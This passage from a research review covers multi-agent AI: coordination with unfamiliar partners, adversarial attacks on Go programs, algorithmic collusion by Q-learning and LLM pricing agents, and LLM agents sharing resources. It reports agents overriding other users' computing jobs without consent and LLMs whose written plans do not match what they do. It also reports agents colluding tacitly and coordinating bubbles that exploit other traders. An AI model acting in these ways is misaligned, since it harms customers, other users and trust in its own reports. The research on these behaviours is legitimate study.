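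Hu and colleagues' method, other-play, stops agents from relying on this kind of code. In each training game, each copy sees the colours under its own random relabelling, so one player's blue may be the other's red. A special meaning for blue hints then fails most of the time, but a hint's literal information still works. In symbols, the method looks for the policy

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\,J\bigl(\pi^1,\phi(\pi^2)\bigr)$$

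Here $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ are the two players' parts of the policy, $J$ is their expected score, and $\phi$ is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged. In the lever game, relabelling shuffles the nine equal levers, so the agents can agree only on the 0.9 lever.

Twelve self-play agents averaged 23.97 points when playing with copies of themselves, but only 2.52 when paired with one another. Training with other-play raised this second score, called cross-play, to 15.32. Training agents to predict which of their cards were playable raised it to 17.65 without other-play and 22.07 with it.

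Twenty members of a board game club played with the best other-play agent and with a leading self-play agent, using the same decks. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. But the self-play agent had averaged 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed only in the random numbers used in training, so its good cross-play score did not mean it could play well with people.

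Other-play also needs a list of the game's symmetries. That is easy for card colours but much harder for a road junction.

Cross-play tests usually pair agents trained with one team's code, whereas real agents come from different developers. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, imitated this variety by changing the technical details of the other-play training method in another card game, Yokai. Agents from different versions averaged 4.85 points together, compared with 4.89 for separately trained agents from the same version. This supports the usual test for one method in one game, but every version still used other-play.

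### Learning the conventions that people already use

Agents without private codes may still not know the codes people share. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) introduced Hanabi bots built from a large set of human games, which make this easier to measure. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) used these bots and another that follows conventions published by a group of Hanabi players. The table shows average scores in two-player games, where a game counts as zero if the players make three mistakes.

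| Method | With its own copy | With a separately trained agent | With bots built from human games | With the bot that follows published conventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 24.5 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 4.0 |
| Self-play with more randomness in training | 24.5 | 24.4 | 11.6 | 4.4 |
| Off-belief learning, which limits what agents read into a partner's moves | 24.1 | 23.8 | 19.7 | 5.2 |
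| Program written by the LLM Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.6 | 19.5 | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| The same, with the conventions supplied in writing | 21.8 | 20.8 | 18.2 | 20.3 |
| Self-play guided by a program that GPT-6 Astra wrote from the conventions | 24.3 | 24.1 | 21.8 | 22.0 |

More randomness in training almost closes the gap between self-play and cross-play, an effect *High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) also reports. But agents trained this way do no better than ordinary self-play agents when paired with the bots built from human games. They share a way of playing that people don't use.

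In the guided self-play in the last row, an LLM turns written human conventions into a program, and a neural network then learns by self-play with a penalty for departing from the program's choices. A similar penalty kept Diplodocus close to human play in Diplomacy. The trained network scores higher with the convention-following bot than that bot does with a copy of itself (21.05).

People also find it hard to play with unfamiliar partners. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) paired players with strangers at Hanabi and found that two agents based on human play did better than experts with more than 500 hours of experience. The experts did clearly better than the agents when their partners were also experts, although each group had played few games.

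### Language models as partners

Chirra and colleagues gave each LLM a description of a game and two hours to write a program that would work with unknown partners. The model could test its drafts only by self-play and had no internet access. Each run started from scratch with differently worded instructions, and the finished program played without the LLM.

These programs set new records for cross-play in Yokai and in Overcooked V2, a harder version of the cooking game. In one kitchen where partners have to settle on a convention during the game, ordinary self-play agents scored 145 with their own copies and −81 with separately trained agents. GPT-6 Astra's programs scored 161 and 155 in the same two pairings. Programs written by different companies' models also worked well together.

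Memory of the benchmark probably doesn't explain this, because GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six kitchens and the models also did well in two new ones. However, the models may share ideas of what is natural because they learned from similar text. That could help with human partners too, but no people took part in these tests.

Models that act directly, without time to write and test a program, have had more trouble. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. The pair gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can signal with a light for free, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob can see the animal. Without an agreed code, Bob learns nothing from the light and his guess earns 0 points on average, whereas removing the wall guarantees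 a net 5.

Gemini 3 Pro used "light on" to mean a cat, while GPT-5.2 took it to mean a dog. Telling the models that their partner was a copy of themselves made things worse. GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall about 75% of the time to about 5%, and otherwise turned the light on for both animals. *For Your Eyes Only* (2026) also found, in a word-signalling game, that different models coordinated less well than copies of the same model.

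The models in Hayler and colleagues' main tests were older than those that Chirra and colleagues used, but newer models weren't consistently better. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2, yet it wrote programs that beat all the earlier methods in Overcooked V2. The chance to test and revise therefore seems to matter as well as the model, although the games also differ. In the cat-and-dog game, giving both agents the same written principles for coordination helped most directly, and they then consistently chose the safe option. The agents' developers would have to agree on the principles beforehand, but not on a code for each game.

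### More kitchens and more partners

Jha and colleagues have since run the experiment that Carroll and colleagues suggested. According to *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), Jha's team trained self-play agents across many kitchens without human data and found that they worked well with people. Training in a variety of situations can therefore replace some of the experience with human partners.

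In a simple task where two agents must meet at the same goal, agents trained by self-play, meaning with copies of themselves, formed conventions and did worse with new partners. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a set of self-play agents across many environments, then trained a new agent to work with all of them. The new agent also had to predict what would happen next, which depends partly on what its partner does. With new partners in new places, it scored about twice as high as agents trained by self-play alone.

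In Overcooked, 73 people scored higher with this agent than with any of five alternatives, and rated it more adaptable and less frustrating. The human test covered only two kitchens, but the agent had trained on neither, while most of its rivals had trained on the kitchen they were tested in. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) also improved play with people by blocking off some game states during training, which exposed their agents to many kinds of imperfect partner.

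### Superhuman Go programs that lose

None of these partners wanted the agent to fail, but an opponent in Go does. Go is also a two-player zero-sum game, so if the number of players were the only problem, self-play should be safe in Go.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learned by self-play much as AlphaZero did. They trained an opponent against a fixed copy of KataGo and let it use KataGo's neural network to predict replies. Trained with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, the opponent won more than 97% of games against a superhuman version. It still won 72% when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move.

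The opponent was bad enough at Go to lose to amateurs. It won by steering KataGo into a type of position that KataGo misjudged. Human experts learned to do the same without a computer's help, and the attack also worked on Go programs that the opponent had never trained against.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. In the first, KataGo's developer had added examples of the attack to its training. For the other two, Tseng and colleagues trained a program through nine rounds of attack and defence, and built another with a different type of neural network. They then trained new opponents against each program. The table combines their results with one from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI.

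| Defended program | Positions examined per move | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo with examples of the attack, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same program | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo with more examples, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Program after nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| The same program, against the last opponent from those rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Program with a different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

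The defences made attacks harder. The opponent that won 81% of games against the nine-round program won only 4% when that program examined 4,096 positions per move. Defending against any one known attack also took few resources. But each time, training produced a new opponent that won often, usually with a variation on the original attack.

Self-play had therefore not reached the strategy that the minimax theorem guarantees. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because an opponent with the same strengths and blind spots does little to push a program to explore unusual positions. They suggest trying methods that train against a varied population or aim more directly at an equilibrium. DORA had a similar weakness in two-player Diplomacy.

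This failure differs from the one in Overcooked. Better training could in principle make a Go program unbeatable, since a safe strategy exists. In the lever game, however, an agent that always chooses the fourth lever is already at an equilibrium, so no amount of further self-play will prepare it for a partner who chooses the seventh.

### What trading, driving and negotiation share with these games

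A deployed system may depend on others to make a choice that matches its own, or it may face others who profit from finding its mistakes.

| System | Does it need a matching choice? | Do others profit from its mistakes? |
|---|---|---|
| Trading | Rarely, on an anonymous exchange | Yes, often directly |
| Driving | Often, as when two cars meet on a narrow road | Usually not, though a driver could push ahead of a car that always gives way |
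| Negotiation | Often, since both sides must understand what an offer implies | Yes, because a needless concession benefits the other side |

Driving is the real-world setting most like Overcooked. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports that Gigaflow, a self-play system, drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents. But the other cars were also trained by self-play, so this is like testing an agent with copies of itself. The paper's own attempt to reproduce Gigaflow performed less well, and its cars drove differently from humans in some respects. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that cars trained by self-play may behave unpredictably around people, and its method keeps them close to a model of human driving during training.

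*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) offers more encouraging evidence that driving skills learned by self-play in simulation can carry over to real-world images. But this evidence concerns what the car sees, and doesn't show whether other drivers would expect what it does. Developers can at least train on plenty of recorded human driving, and real roads offer the variety that helped in Overcooked.

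A trading program has less need of a shared convention, but opponents trained specifically to beat it are a greater risk. Wang and colleagues' attack relied on repeated games against a fixed copy of KataGo, while trading firms can keep their programs private and change them. Secrecy makes such training harder but may not prevent an attack, since the one on KataGo also beat other Go programs.

Negotiating agents need to understand unfamiliar partners who may gain by misleading them. If a company builds its negotiator on a publicly available LLM, the other side can practise against the same model as often as it likes before the negotiation.

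## Learning agents in simulated markets

The informed traders in Kyle's market would all earn more if they all held back, but each can gain by trading harder than the rest. It is hard to find out whether real trading programs have learned to hold back because, as Goldstein (2026) points out in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, there are no data on which firms use which algorithms. Researchers instead build small artificial markets and let learning programs trade or set prices in them. In several of these markets, the programs earned well above the competitive profit without being told to cooperate. But Tran and Yu showed in October 2026 that two pairs of agents can charge the same high prices for different reasons, and that only one pair may be colluding.

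### Why high prices are not enough

Suppose two ferry companies serve the same island and both charge £20, although competition would bring the fare down to £12. Either could win most of the passengers for a week by charging £18. If each holds back because it expects the other to respond with weeks of £10 fares, both keep their profits above the competitive level without an agreement, which economists call tacit collusion.

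The companies might also charge £20 because neither has ever tried a lower fare, or because both managers like round numbers. Passengers pay the same whatever the reason, but the remedy differs. If the companies have only misjudged their market, better information or pricing software might bring fares down. These would not help if the threat of retaliation were keeping fares up, because the companies already know what they would gain from a cut and what it would cost them later.

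Researchers often can't tell from past prices which explanation is right, because a threat that works is never carried out. But in a simulation, they can force one company to cut its fare and see how the other responds.

### How Q-learning sellers respond to a price cut

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) ran this kind of test in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Two simulated firms set prices at the same time in repeated rounds, and customers shift gradually towards the cheaper one. Each firm uses Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of the estimated value of each action in each situation. The situation is the pair of prices from the previous round, so a firm can learn to react to its rival's last price.

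After each round, the program updates one entry in its table:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\Bigl[\pi+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\Bigr]$$

Here $s$ is the situation, $a$ is the price the firm chose, $\pi$ is the profit it earned and $s'$ is the situation that followed. $\gamma$ is the weight on the future, and $\alpha$ is the weight on the latest experience. Suppose the table's entry for a price is 10. The firm charges that price, earns 0.5 and reaches a situation whose highest entry is 10.4. With $\gamma$ at 0.95, the new estimate is 0.5 + 0.95 × 10.4 = 10.38. With $\alpha$ at 0.15, the entry rises from 10 to about 10.06.

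The firm mostly charges the price with the highest entry, but it sometimes tries one at random. In a typical set-up, all of its prices are random at first, but only about 2% are after a million rounds.

To measure the result, researchers place the average profit $\bar\pi$ on a scale from the competitive (Nash) profit $\pi^N$ to the profit each firm would earn if they acted as a monopoly, $\pi^M$:

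$$\text{profit index}=\frac{\bar\pi-\pi^N}{\pi^M-\pi^N}$$

Calvano and colleagues found profits well above zero on this scale. When they forced one firm to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to high prices. When Tran and Yu repeated the experiment, the firms reached a profit index of 0.86. One round after a forced cut, the rival cut its price by 1.3 times as much, and the firm that had cut first ended up losing money.

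Economists still disagree about what such responses prove. Tran and Yu cite several papers that attribute the responses to side effects of how the programs learn. In another paper they cite, sellers using more advanced reinforcement learning settled closer to the competitive price.

### Traders that hold back through threats or bad luck

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) replaced the informed traders in a version of Kyle's market with Q-learning programs. They also included investors who buy more when the price falls below the asset's usual value, whatever the reason for the fall. Each program received the asset's current value and had a memory of only the previous round. In a wide range of conditions, the programs traded less aggressively than they would have under competition and earned higher profits, for two different reasons.

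With little noise trading and inefficient prices, the programs learned to punish cheating. If the price moved much further than it would with everyone holding back, they all traded aggressively for a while, which hurt whoever had cheated. This works only if prices are clear enough to reveal cheating and the traders' own orders move the price little enough to leave a profit worth protecting. Dou and colleagues prove that rational traders cannot meet both conditions when noise trading is high or prices are efficient.

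The programs still avoided aggressive orders under those conditions, because of a bias in how they learn. Suppose an aggressive order earns 5 on average but anywhere from −20 to 30 in a given round, depending on the noise traders, while a cautious order reliably earns 4. A few unlucky rounds can push the program's estimate for the aggressive order below 4. The program then stops placing that order, so the estimate stays too low. If lucky rounds push the estimate too high, the program keeps placing the order and the estimate comes back down. Over time, the programs all abandon aggressive orders, and they all earn more as a result.

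| | Threats of punishment | Learning bias |
|---|---|---|
| When it appears | Little noise trading and inefficient prices | Much noise trading or efficient prices |
| Effect of more noise trading | Less extra profit | More extra profit |
| Effect of valuing the future more | More extra profit | Almost none |
| Who mainly pays | Investors who respond only to the price | Noise traders |

Goldstein calls the threats "artificial intelligence" and the bias "artificial stupidity". He notes that neither produced collusive profits at intermediate levels of noise. He and his co-authors count both as collusion because both make markets less liquid and prices less informative, but only the threats meet the definition based on punishment.

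Tran and Yu found strong evidence for the bias and much less for threats of punishment. In their simulated market, Q-learners moved 86% of the way from competitive to cartel trading, but when one was made to trade more aggressively, the other never reacted and the first one profited. Programs that considered only the current round, and so couldn't be deterred by later punishment, traded even less. So did a single Q-learner with no rival to collude with. The bias disappeared when the programs also updated their estimates for orders they hadn't placed.

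With very little noise, the rival did respond, but too weakly to make cheating unprofitable. This may not contradict Dou and colleagues, because they found threats in a market that also included price-sensitive investors, which Tran and Yu's basic market leaves out.

### Language models as sellers

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2026) replaced the Q-learners in the pricing game with LLMs, including GPT-4. Each LLM receives a description of the market, its recent results and its own notes, then sets a price and writes its plans for the next round. The LLMs kept prices above the competitive level, and the wording of the prompt affected how far above it they were.

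Fish and colleagues gave three reasons to think that the threat of punishment influenced the LLMs' pricing. A firm's price tended to follow its rival's previous price, the LLMs wrote about avoiding price wars, and their behaviour changed when the researchers restarted them with different plans in their notes.

None of these is conclusive. Prices can move together without a threat, because a firm that cares only about today's profit also lowers its price somewhat when its rival does. Tran and Yu ran the same set-up with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and told it that only the current round counted. Its prices followed its rival's in the way Fish and colleagues had taken as a sign of punishment, although it had no reason to punish. The models' written plans are also a poor guide to their behaviour, since most of the models that wrote about price wars in Tran and Yu's tests never started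 one.

### Copying a running market

Tran and Yu test for punishment directly, in four steps:

1. They save a market while it is running, including each agent's history and notes and all the random numbers still to come.
2. They make a copy and force one agent in it to deviate for a single round, for example by cutting its price by 10%.
3. They let the original and the copy both run for several more rounds.
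4. They compare the rival's behaviour in the two.

For example, suppose both firms charge 1.81 and the forced cut lowers one firm's price to 1.63. If the rival charges 1.63 in the next round of the copy and 1.81 in the original, it has matched the cut in full, which counts as a response of 1. The two markets share their random numbers, so the cut must have caused the difference. When the researchers made a copy without forcing a cut, an open model made the same choices in 94–98% of cases. Models they could reach only through OpenAI's servers did so in 23–45% of cases, which makes the results for those models noisier.

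When a rival cuts its price, a firm that maximises only today's profit cuts its own price by 0.29 to 0.44 times as much. A response counts as enforcement only if it is larger than that and the original cut is not profitable for the firm that made it. LLMs instructed to punish price cuts met both conditions, so the test can detect punishment.

Changing the scale of the market also reveals which agents only seem to collude. As in Kyle's original model, informed traders should double their orders when noise trading doubles, whether they compete or form a cartel, but a trader with a fixed habit doesn't. The table shows results for two copies of Qwen3-8B, an open LLM not trained in this market, at three noise levels. The index is 0 for competitive trading and 1 for a cartel.

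| Noise volume | Competitive intensity | Cartel intensity | Qwen3-8B's intensity | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.80 | −5.10 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.91 | −1.16 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.06 | 0.93 | 1.37 |

The model behaved almost identically in all three markets, but its behavior would have looked highly competitive to a researcher who studied only the first market and collusive to one who studied only the last.

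### What agents learned from their training partners

Tran and Yu then trained Qwen3-0.6B, a very small LLM, to set prices against different partners. Each unit cost 1 to make, the competitive price was about 1.47, and the monopoly price was about 1.92. After training, they paired each agent with a copy of itself. The table gives the results for the first training run of each kind, with profits as a multiple of the competitive profit.

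| Training partner | Typical price | Profit | Response to a 10% cut | Gain from the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself (self-play) | 1.50 | 1.05 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| A rival that copies the agent's last price | 2.00 | 1.50 | 0.00 | +0.39 |
| A rival that often cheats | 2.00 | 1.49 | 1.00 | −0.18 |

In self-play, the agent learned to set its price 0.50 above its cost and ignore its rival. When the researchers multiplied all costs and prices by ten, it still added about 0.50, and its profit fell to 11% of the competitive level. In the trading market, agents trained by self-play learned to order exactly as many units as the asset's value. At one noise level, this rule happened to earn as much as a cartel would, but the agents followed it even when they traded alone. Self-play gave them no reason to watch their rivals, because each agent's rival was a copy of itself, which never cheats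 systematically.

Undercutting was pointless against the rival that copied the agent's last price, because the rival matched any cut one round later. The agent learned to keep its price high to avoid this punishment, but it never needed to learn to punish a rival's price cuts itself. When it played against a copy of itself, either one could have cut its price by 10% and gained 39% of a round's competitive profit without the other responding.

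The cheating rival charged the monopoly price but undercut it by 10–25% in about half the rounds. The agent could have stopped this for ten rounds at a time by starting a price war, charging well below the competitive price for one round. Instead, it learned to match each cut, because matching paid off in the next round. When two such agents met, each matched the other's cuts, so a 10% cut lost money and the agents enforced a cartel without having been trained to do so.

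The prices and profits of the last two pairs were almost identical, so an authority that saw only that data couldn't have told which pair was colluding.

The enforcement was also fragile. It appeared in four of nine training runs, and in two of those only narrowly. With so few runs, the true share could be from 14% to 79%. In three other runs the agents kept prices high, but a 10% cut was profitable. In the remaining two they undercut each other into a price war. Even in the runs where enforcement appeared, matching deterred only large cuts. A 10% cut gained about 0.395 of a round's competitive profit and cost 0.434 in the next round, when the rival matched it. It was therefore unprofitable only for a firm that valued the next round's profit at more than about 0.91 of the current round's. In the first run, cuts of up to 5% were profitable, while 20% cuts lost heavily.

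None of the LLMs learned to fight price wars without help, although a well-timed war would have earned more than matching. Training can't reinforce a response that the model almost never tries, and each run tried a war only 5 to 23 times in roughly 40,000 responses to cheating. When the researchers replaced one response in ten with a war, the model learned to fight in all four runs, but in three of them it mostly fought only in situations similar to those it had practised in. Q-learners, which try every price, found the war in 49 of 50 runs, but they needed about thirty times as much experience.

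### What is left of the earlier claims

Calvano and colleagues' result holds up best, because the Q-learning sellers also punished price cuts when Tran and Yu repeated the experiment. Dou and colleagues' traders do earn high profits in noisy markets, but they don't punish one another for competing harder, so a trader with a better learning method could take a larger share. Tran and Yu didn't test GPT-4, so it remains unclear whether that model enforced high prices in Fish and colleagues' experiments.

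The researchers found one LLM that punished price cuts without being instructed to. GPT-5.2, with a high reasoning setting and the same kind of notes that Fish and colleagues used, matched forced cuts in full. However, it reached stable, cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not significantly above the competitive level. When the researchers told the model in one of those two sessions that only the current round counted, it followed cuts by just 0.40, about what a firm with no plan to punish would do. Its notes still included an instruction to match cuts, so the punishment seems to have depended on the model taking future profits into account.

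In the trading market, no LLM punished other traders unless told to. GPT-5.5 traded almost exactly at the Nash equilibrium. Letting traders message each other made little difference. Copies of Qwen3-8B proposed acting together in about 80% of their messages, but they never threatened each other and didn't respond when one of them deviated.

These results show that a high price or profit in a simulation is not enough to establish collusion, and much of the earlier work on LLMs didn't provide the further evidence needed. The results don't rule out collusion by LLM traders, because the trained models were tiny by current standards and the test forces a deviation for just one round, so it could miss an agent that punishes only repeated cheating.

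### Planning traders and shared models

The Q-learners in these markets react to the recent past. Dou, Goldstein and Ji have since given their traders a planning component that anticipates how today's trades will affect later prices. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes a market that also includes feedback traders, who buy when the price has been rising and sell when it has been falling. When good news arrived, the planning traders bought together and pushed the price above the asset's value. The feedback traders then bought too, and the planning traders sold to them at the inflated price.

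Coordinating a bubble is harder than coordinating to hold back. Once the price is far too high, each planner wants to sell before the others do, and if the bubble never grows large, the others can do little to punish whoever spoiled it. When feedback trading was strong, the programs still learned to coordinate a bubble without communicating, using a more elaborate version of the price-based threats. This would be more worrying than ordinary collusion because it makes prices less stable as well as less fair. Nobody has published a test like Tran and Yu's on these planning traders. The feedback traders in the model also cannot learn that they are being exploited, though real ones might.

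Programs can also destabilise a market without any plan to do so, if enough of them use the same method. *Ex Machina* simulates investors deciding whether to withdraw from a mutual fund. Large withdrawals hurt those who stay, so each investor has more reason to leave if others are leaving. Q-learning investors coordinated with each other but tended to withdraw too early, which made the fund more fragile. LLM investors stayed closer to the theoretical benchmark, but their predictions of what the others would do differed, so they coordinated less well.

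Sharing a model affects collusion too. Dou and colleagues gave all their traders the same algorithm and settings, which they say helps collusion but isn't necessary for it. When they let the traders choose how sophisticated their learning was, the traders sometimes all chose a cruder method, although any one of them could have gained by upgrading alone. The four runs in which Tran and Yu's LLMs enforced high prices also involved two copies of one model. Competing firms could end up using the same model if they bought their pricing software from the same supplier.

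### LLMs in a double auction

A market of AI agents can fail to reach the competitive outcome even without collusion. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) repeated the economist Vernon Smith's classic 1962 experiment with LLMs in place of people. The experiment uses a double auction, the format of most stock exchanges, in which buyers post bids, sellers post asking prices, and a trade happens when a bid meets an asking price.

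The market had 11 buyers and 11 sellers, each of whom could trade one unit per round. Each buyer had a private maximum price and each seller a private minimum, ranging from $0.75 to $3.25. If everyone with something to gain traded at a single price, that price would be $2.00 and there would be six trades, but nobody in the market knew this. The table compares the results, averaged over ten runs for each LLM.

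| Traders | Trades in round 5 | Average price in round 5 | Typical distance from $2.00, round 1 | Typical distance from $2.00, round 5 | Share of possible gains achieved in round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, in Smith's experiment | 6 | $2.03 | $0.24 | $0.07 | Not reported |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.2 | $2.13 | $0.55 | $0.23 | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | $1.82 | $0.40 | $0.31 | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | $2.24 | $0.49 | $0.56 | 72% |

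People's prices approached $2.00 over the five rounds. Of the LLMs, only GPT-5.4 mini, the smallest, showed a similar trend, and its prices ended up about three times as far from $2.00 as people's did. Copies of the larger GPT-5.4 held out for better prices, improving their offers by one cent at a time. They often never agreed on a price, so many worthwhile trades didn't happen, and together they lost about a third of what they could have earned. Gode and Sunder's random bidders did nearly as well as people, so a lack of strategic reasoning probably wasn't the reason GPT-5.4's copies did badly.

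The comparison with people rests on one session from 1962, and the rules may have favoured quick deals. The simulation picked one trader at a time and stopped each round after 300 turns, or about 14 turns per trader if nobody had traded. A longer round might have left more time for small steps. The experiment is still a reason for caution in studies of collusion. If LLMs miss the competitive price even in a market with 22 traders and no sign of a cartel, a price above that level in a market with two sellers may also reflect poor bargaining.

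### One agent for each person

Agents that act for different people also have trouble outside markets. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams of agents, one per user, with a single coordinator that served all the users. The users needed the same limited resource: a computing budget, a queue for merging code before a release, a clinic's calendar, or a shared order or booking. Their requests competed, but reasonable compromises were available.

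Teams did worse than the coordinator in all four settings. In the computing budget setting, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for the coordinator. Without messages, they achieved 7%. The gap was smaller in the code queue setting, where teams achieved 81% and the coordinator achieved 92%.

The reasons had little to do with greed. As teams sharing the computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. With group orders, agents almost always received the message they needed but often placed the order before reading it. In more direct conflicts, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' computing jobs without consent four to seven times per run, while Claude Opus 5 never did.

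Fixes suited to the setting worked well. Blocking an agent from ordering until it had read its messages made 73% of the failed Opus 5 runs succeed, compared with about 46% for retrying alone. In the clinic, clearer instructions on booking urgent patients raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. Opus 5 teams in the clinic also did better without messages, perhaps because they could still share notes on patients.

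The coordinator has an advantage partly because it sees every request at once and has no single user to favour. For the same reason, the comparison can't carry over directly to markets, where one agent that set prices for all the sellers would be a monopolist. Failing to coordinate leaves clinic patients worse off but would benefit customers in a market, so whether a group of agents ought to coordinate depends on who is outside the group.

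### From a simulated market to a real one

Goldstein argues that simulations of AI traders are more trustworthy than laboratory experiments with people, because people may behave differently in a laboratory and algorithms won't. A Q-learner will indeed learn the same way wherever it runs, provided the market is the same. But a real market has more participants, changing rules, rivals who rewrite their programs and customers who go elsewhere, so a Q-learner trained there could end up with quite different values in its table.

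The learning times are also unrealistic. Tran and Yu, following Calvano and colleagues, trained Q-learners for three million rounds. That would take more than 8,000 years for a shop that changed its price once a day, and almost six years for one that changed it every minute. A firm would have to train such a program in a simulation first, and what the program learned would depend on how well the simulated rivals matched the real ones. LLMs avoid this problem because they can set reasonable prices from the start, but their behaviour changes with the wording of the prompt and with each new model.

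Using real historical data doesn't solve the problem for LLMs, because their training data may include what happened next. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which the Sharpe ratios of LLM trading agents, a measure of return relative to risk, fell by 51 to 62% when the agents were tested on a period after their training data ended. In other studies the paper reviews, telling models to ignore later knowledge didn't help.

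Simulations can also understate the danger of collusion, because real firms' agents may have longer memories, more ways to communicate and years of contact with the same rivals, any of which might make collusion easier than it was for Tran and Yu's small models. A simulation can show that a certain kind of program is able to collude, and under what conditions, but not how many deployed programs do.

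The copying test can't settle this on its own either, because nobody can copy a live market and rerun it with one price changed. An auditor would have to run a firm's program in a simulated copy of its market, which may not be realistic, or compare similar markets where only some sellers use pricing algorithms, as economists have done with petrol stations.

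## Language models tested in games and in live trading

The same LLM can play poker and trade shares without retraining, so researchers can test it at both. If practice at games improved a model's general reasoning, it might also make the model a better trader. Nobody has tested both steps together, but experiments have tested whether training on games improves other kinds of reasoning, mostly mathematics, and a few public trials have given models real money to trade.

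### From self-play to mathematics

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models by self-play on three two-player text games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker, and a negotiation game in which the players swap goods that they value differently. One network played both sides, with a prompt telling it which side it was on. It wrote out its reasoning before each move and got a reward only at the end of the game: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. This reward made even the negotiation game zero-sum, although a swap could leave both players better off.

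One side often has an advantage, such as the first move in tic-tac-toe. Liu and colleagues therefore kept a running average $b$ of the results for each side of each game, and trained the model on how far each result $R$ differed from that average:

$$b\leftarrow\alpha b+(1-\alpha)R,\qquad A=R-b$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how slowly the average changes, and $A$ is the training signal. If the first player at tic-tac-toe averages 0.4, a win as first player counts as +0.6 and a loss as −1.4. Without this correction, the model's written reasoning gradually shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none.

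Training ran for 400 steps of 128 samples each on eight graphics chips and included no mathematics questions. Liu and colleagues then tested the models on eight benchmarks, six mainly mathematical and two covering science and general knowledge. The table shows their average scores in per cent and, for comparison, those of models that learned by imitating 25,000 games played by a larger model.

| Model | Before training | After imitating games | After self-play | Gain from self-play |
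|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 | 10.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 | 10.1 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 | 1.4 |

All five models improved, but the three large gains were in base models, which have learned to continue text but have had little training in answering questions. The other two, which had already learned to follow instructions or reason step by step, gained two points or less. Self-play may therefore have taught the base models to use abilities they already had, such as working through a problem in order and finishing with a clear answer.

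The game results fit that explanation. Before self-play, Qwen3-4B-Base won 17.5% of its tic-tac-toe games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, while a program that moved at random won 24.5%. After self-play on all three games, the model's average win rate across six games was 59.5%. The instruction-following version of the same model, which Liu and colleagues did not train on games, averaged 57.6%.

### Which habits carried over

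To see how games could help with mathematics, Liu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to look for three habits of reasoning in 290 game records and 46,792 answers to mathematics questions. The table shows how often each appeared late in training.

| Habit | In games | In mathematics answers |
|---|---|---|
| Working through cases one by one | 72% | 71% |
| Spotting patterns | 35% | 45% |
| Calculating expected values | 78% | 28% |

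Expected-value calculation, weighting each possible result by its probability, is the most useful of the three for a trader, but it carried over least. This may be due more to the questions than to the model, because many mathematics problems involve no chance. Working through cases is as common in ordinary mathematics as in games, so its high rate is weak evidence that the habit came from games.

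The game a model trained on affected how well it played other games. A model trained only on Kuhn poker won 91.7% of its games of Pig Dice, a game about when to stop taking risks, against models trained only on tic-tac-toe or only on negotiation. The model trained only on negotiation won 1.1%. On the reasoning benchmarks, however, training on poker alone raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score to 43.4%, and including the other two games added only about one point.

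### Would meaningless rewards have worked as well?

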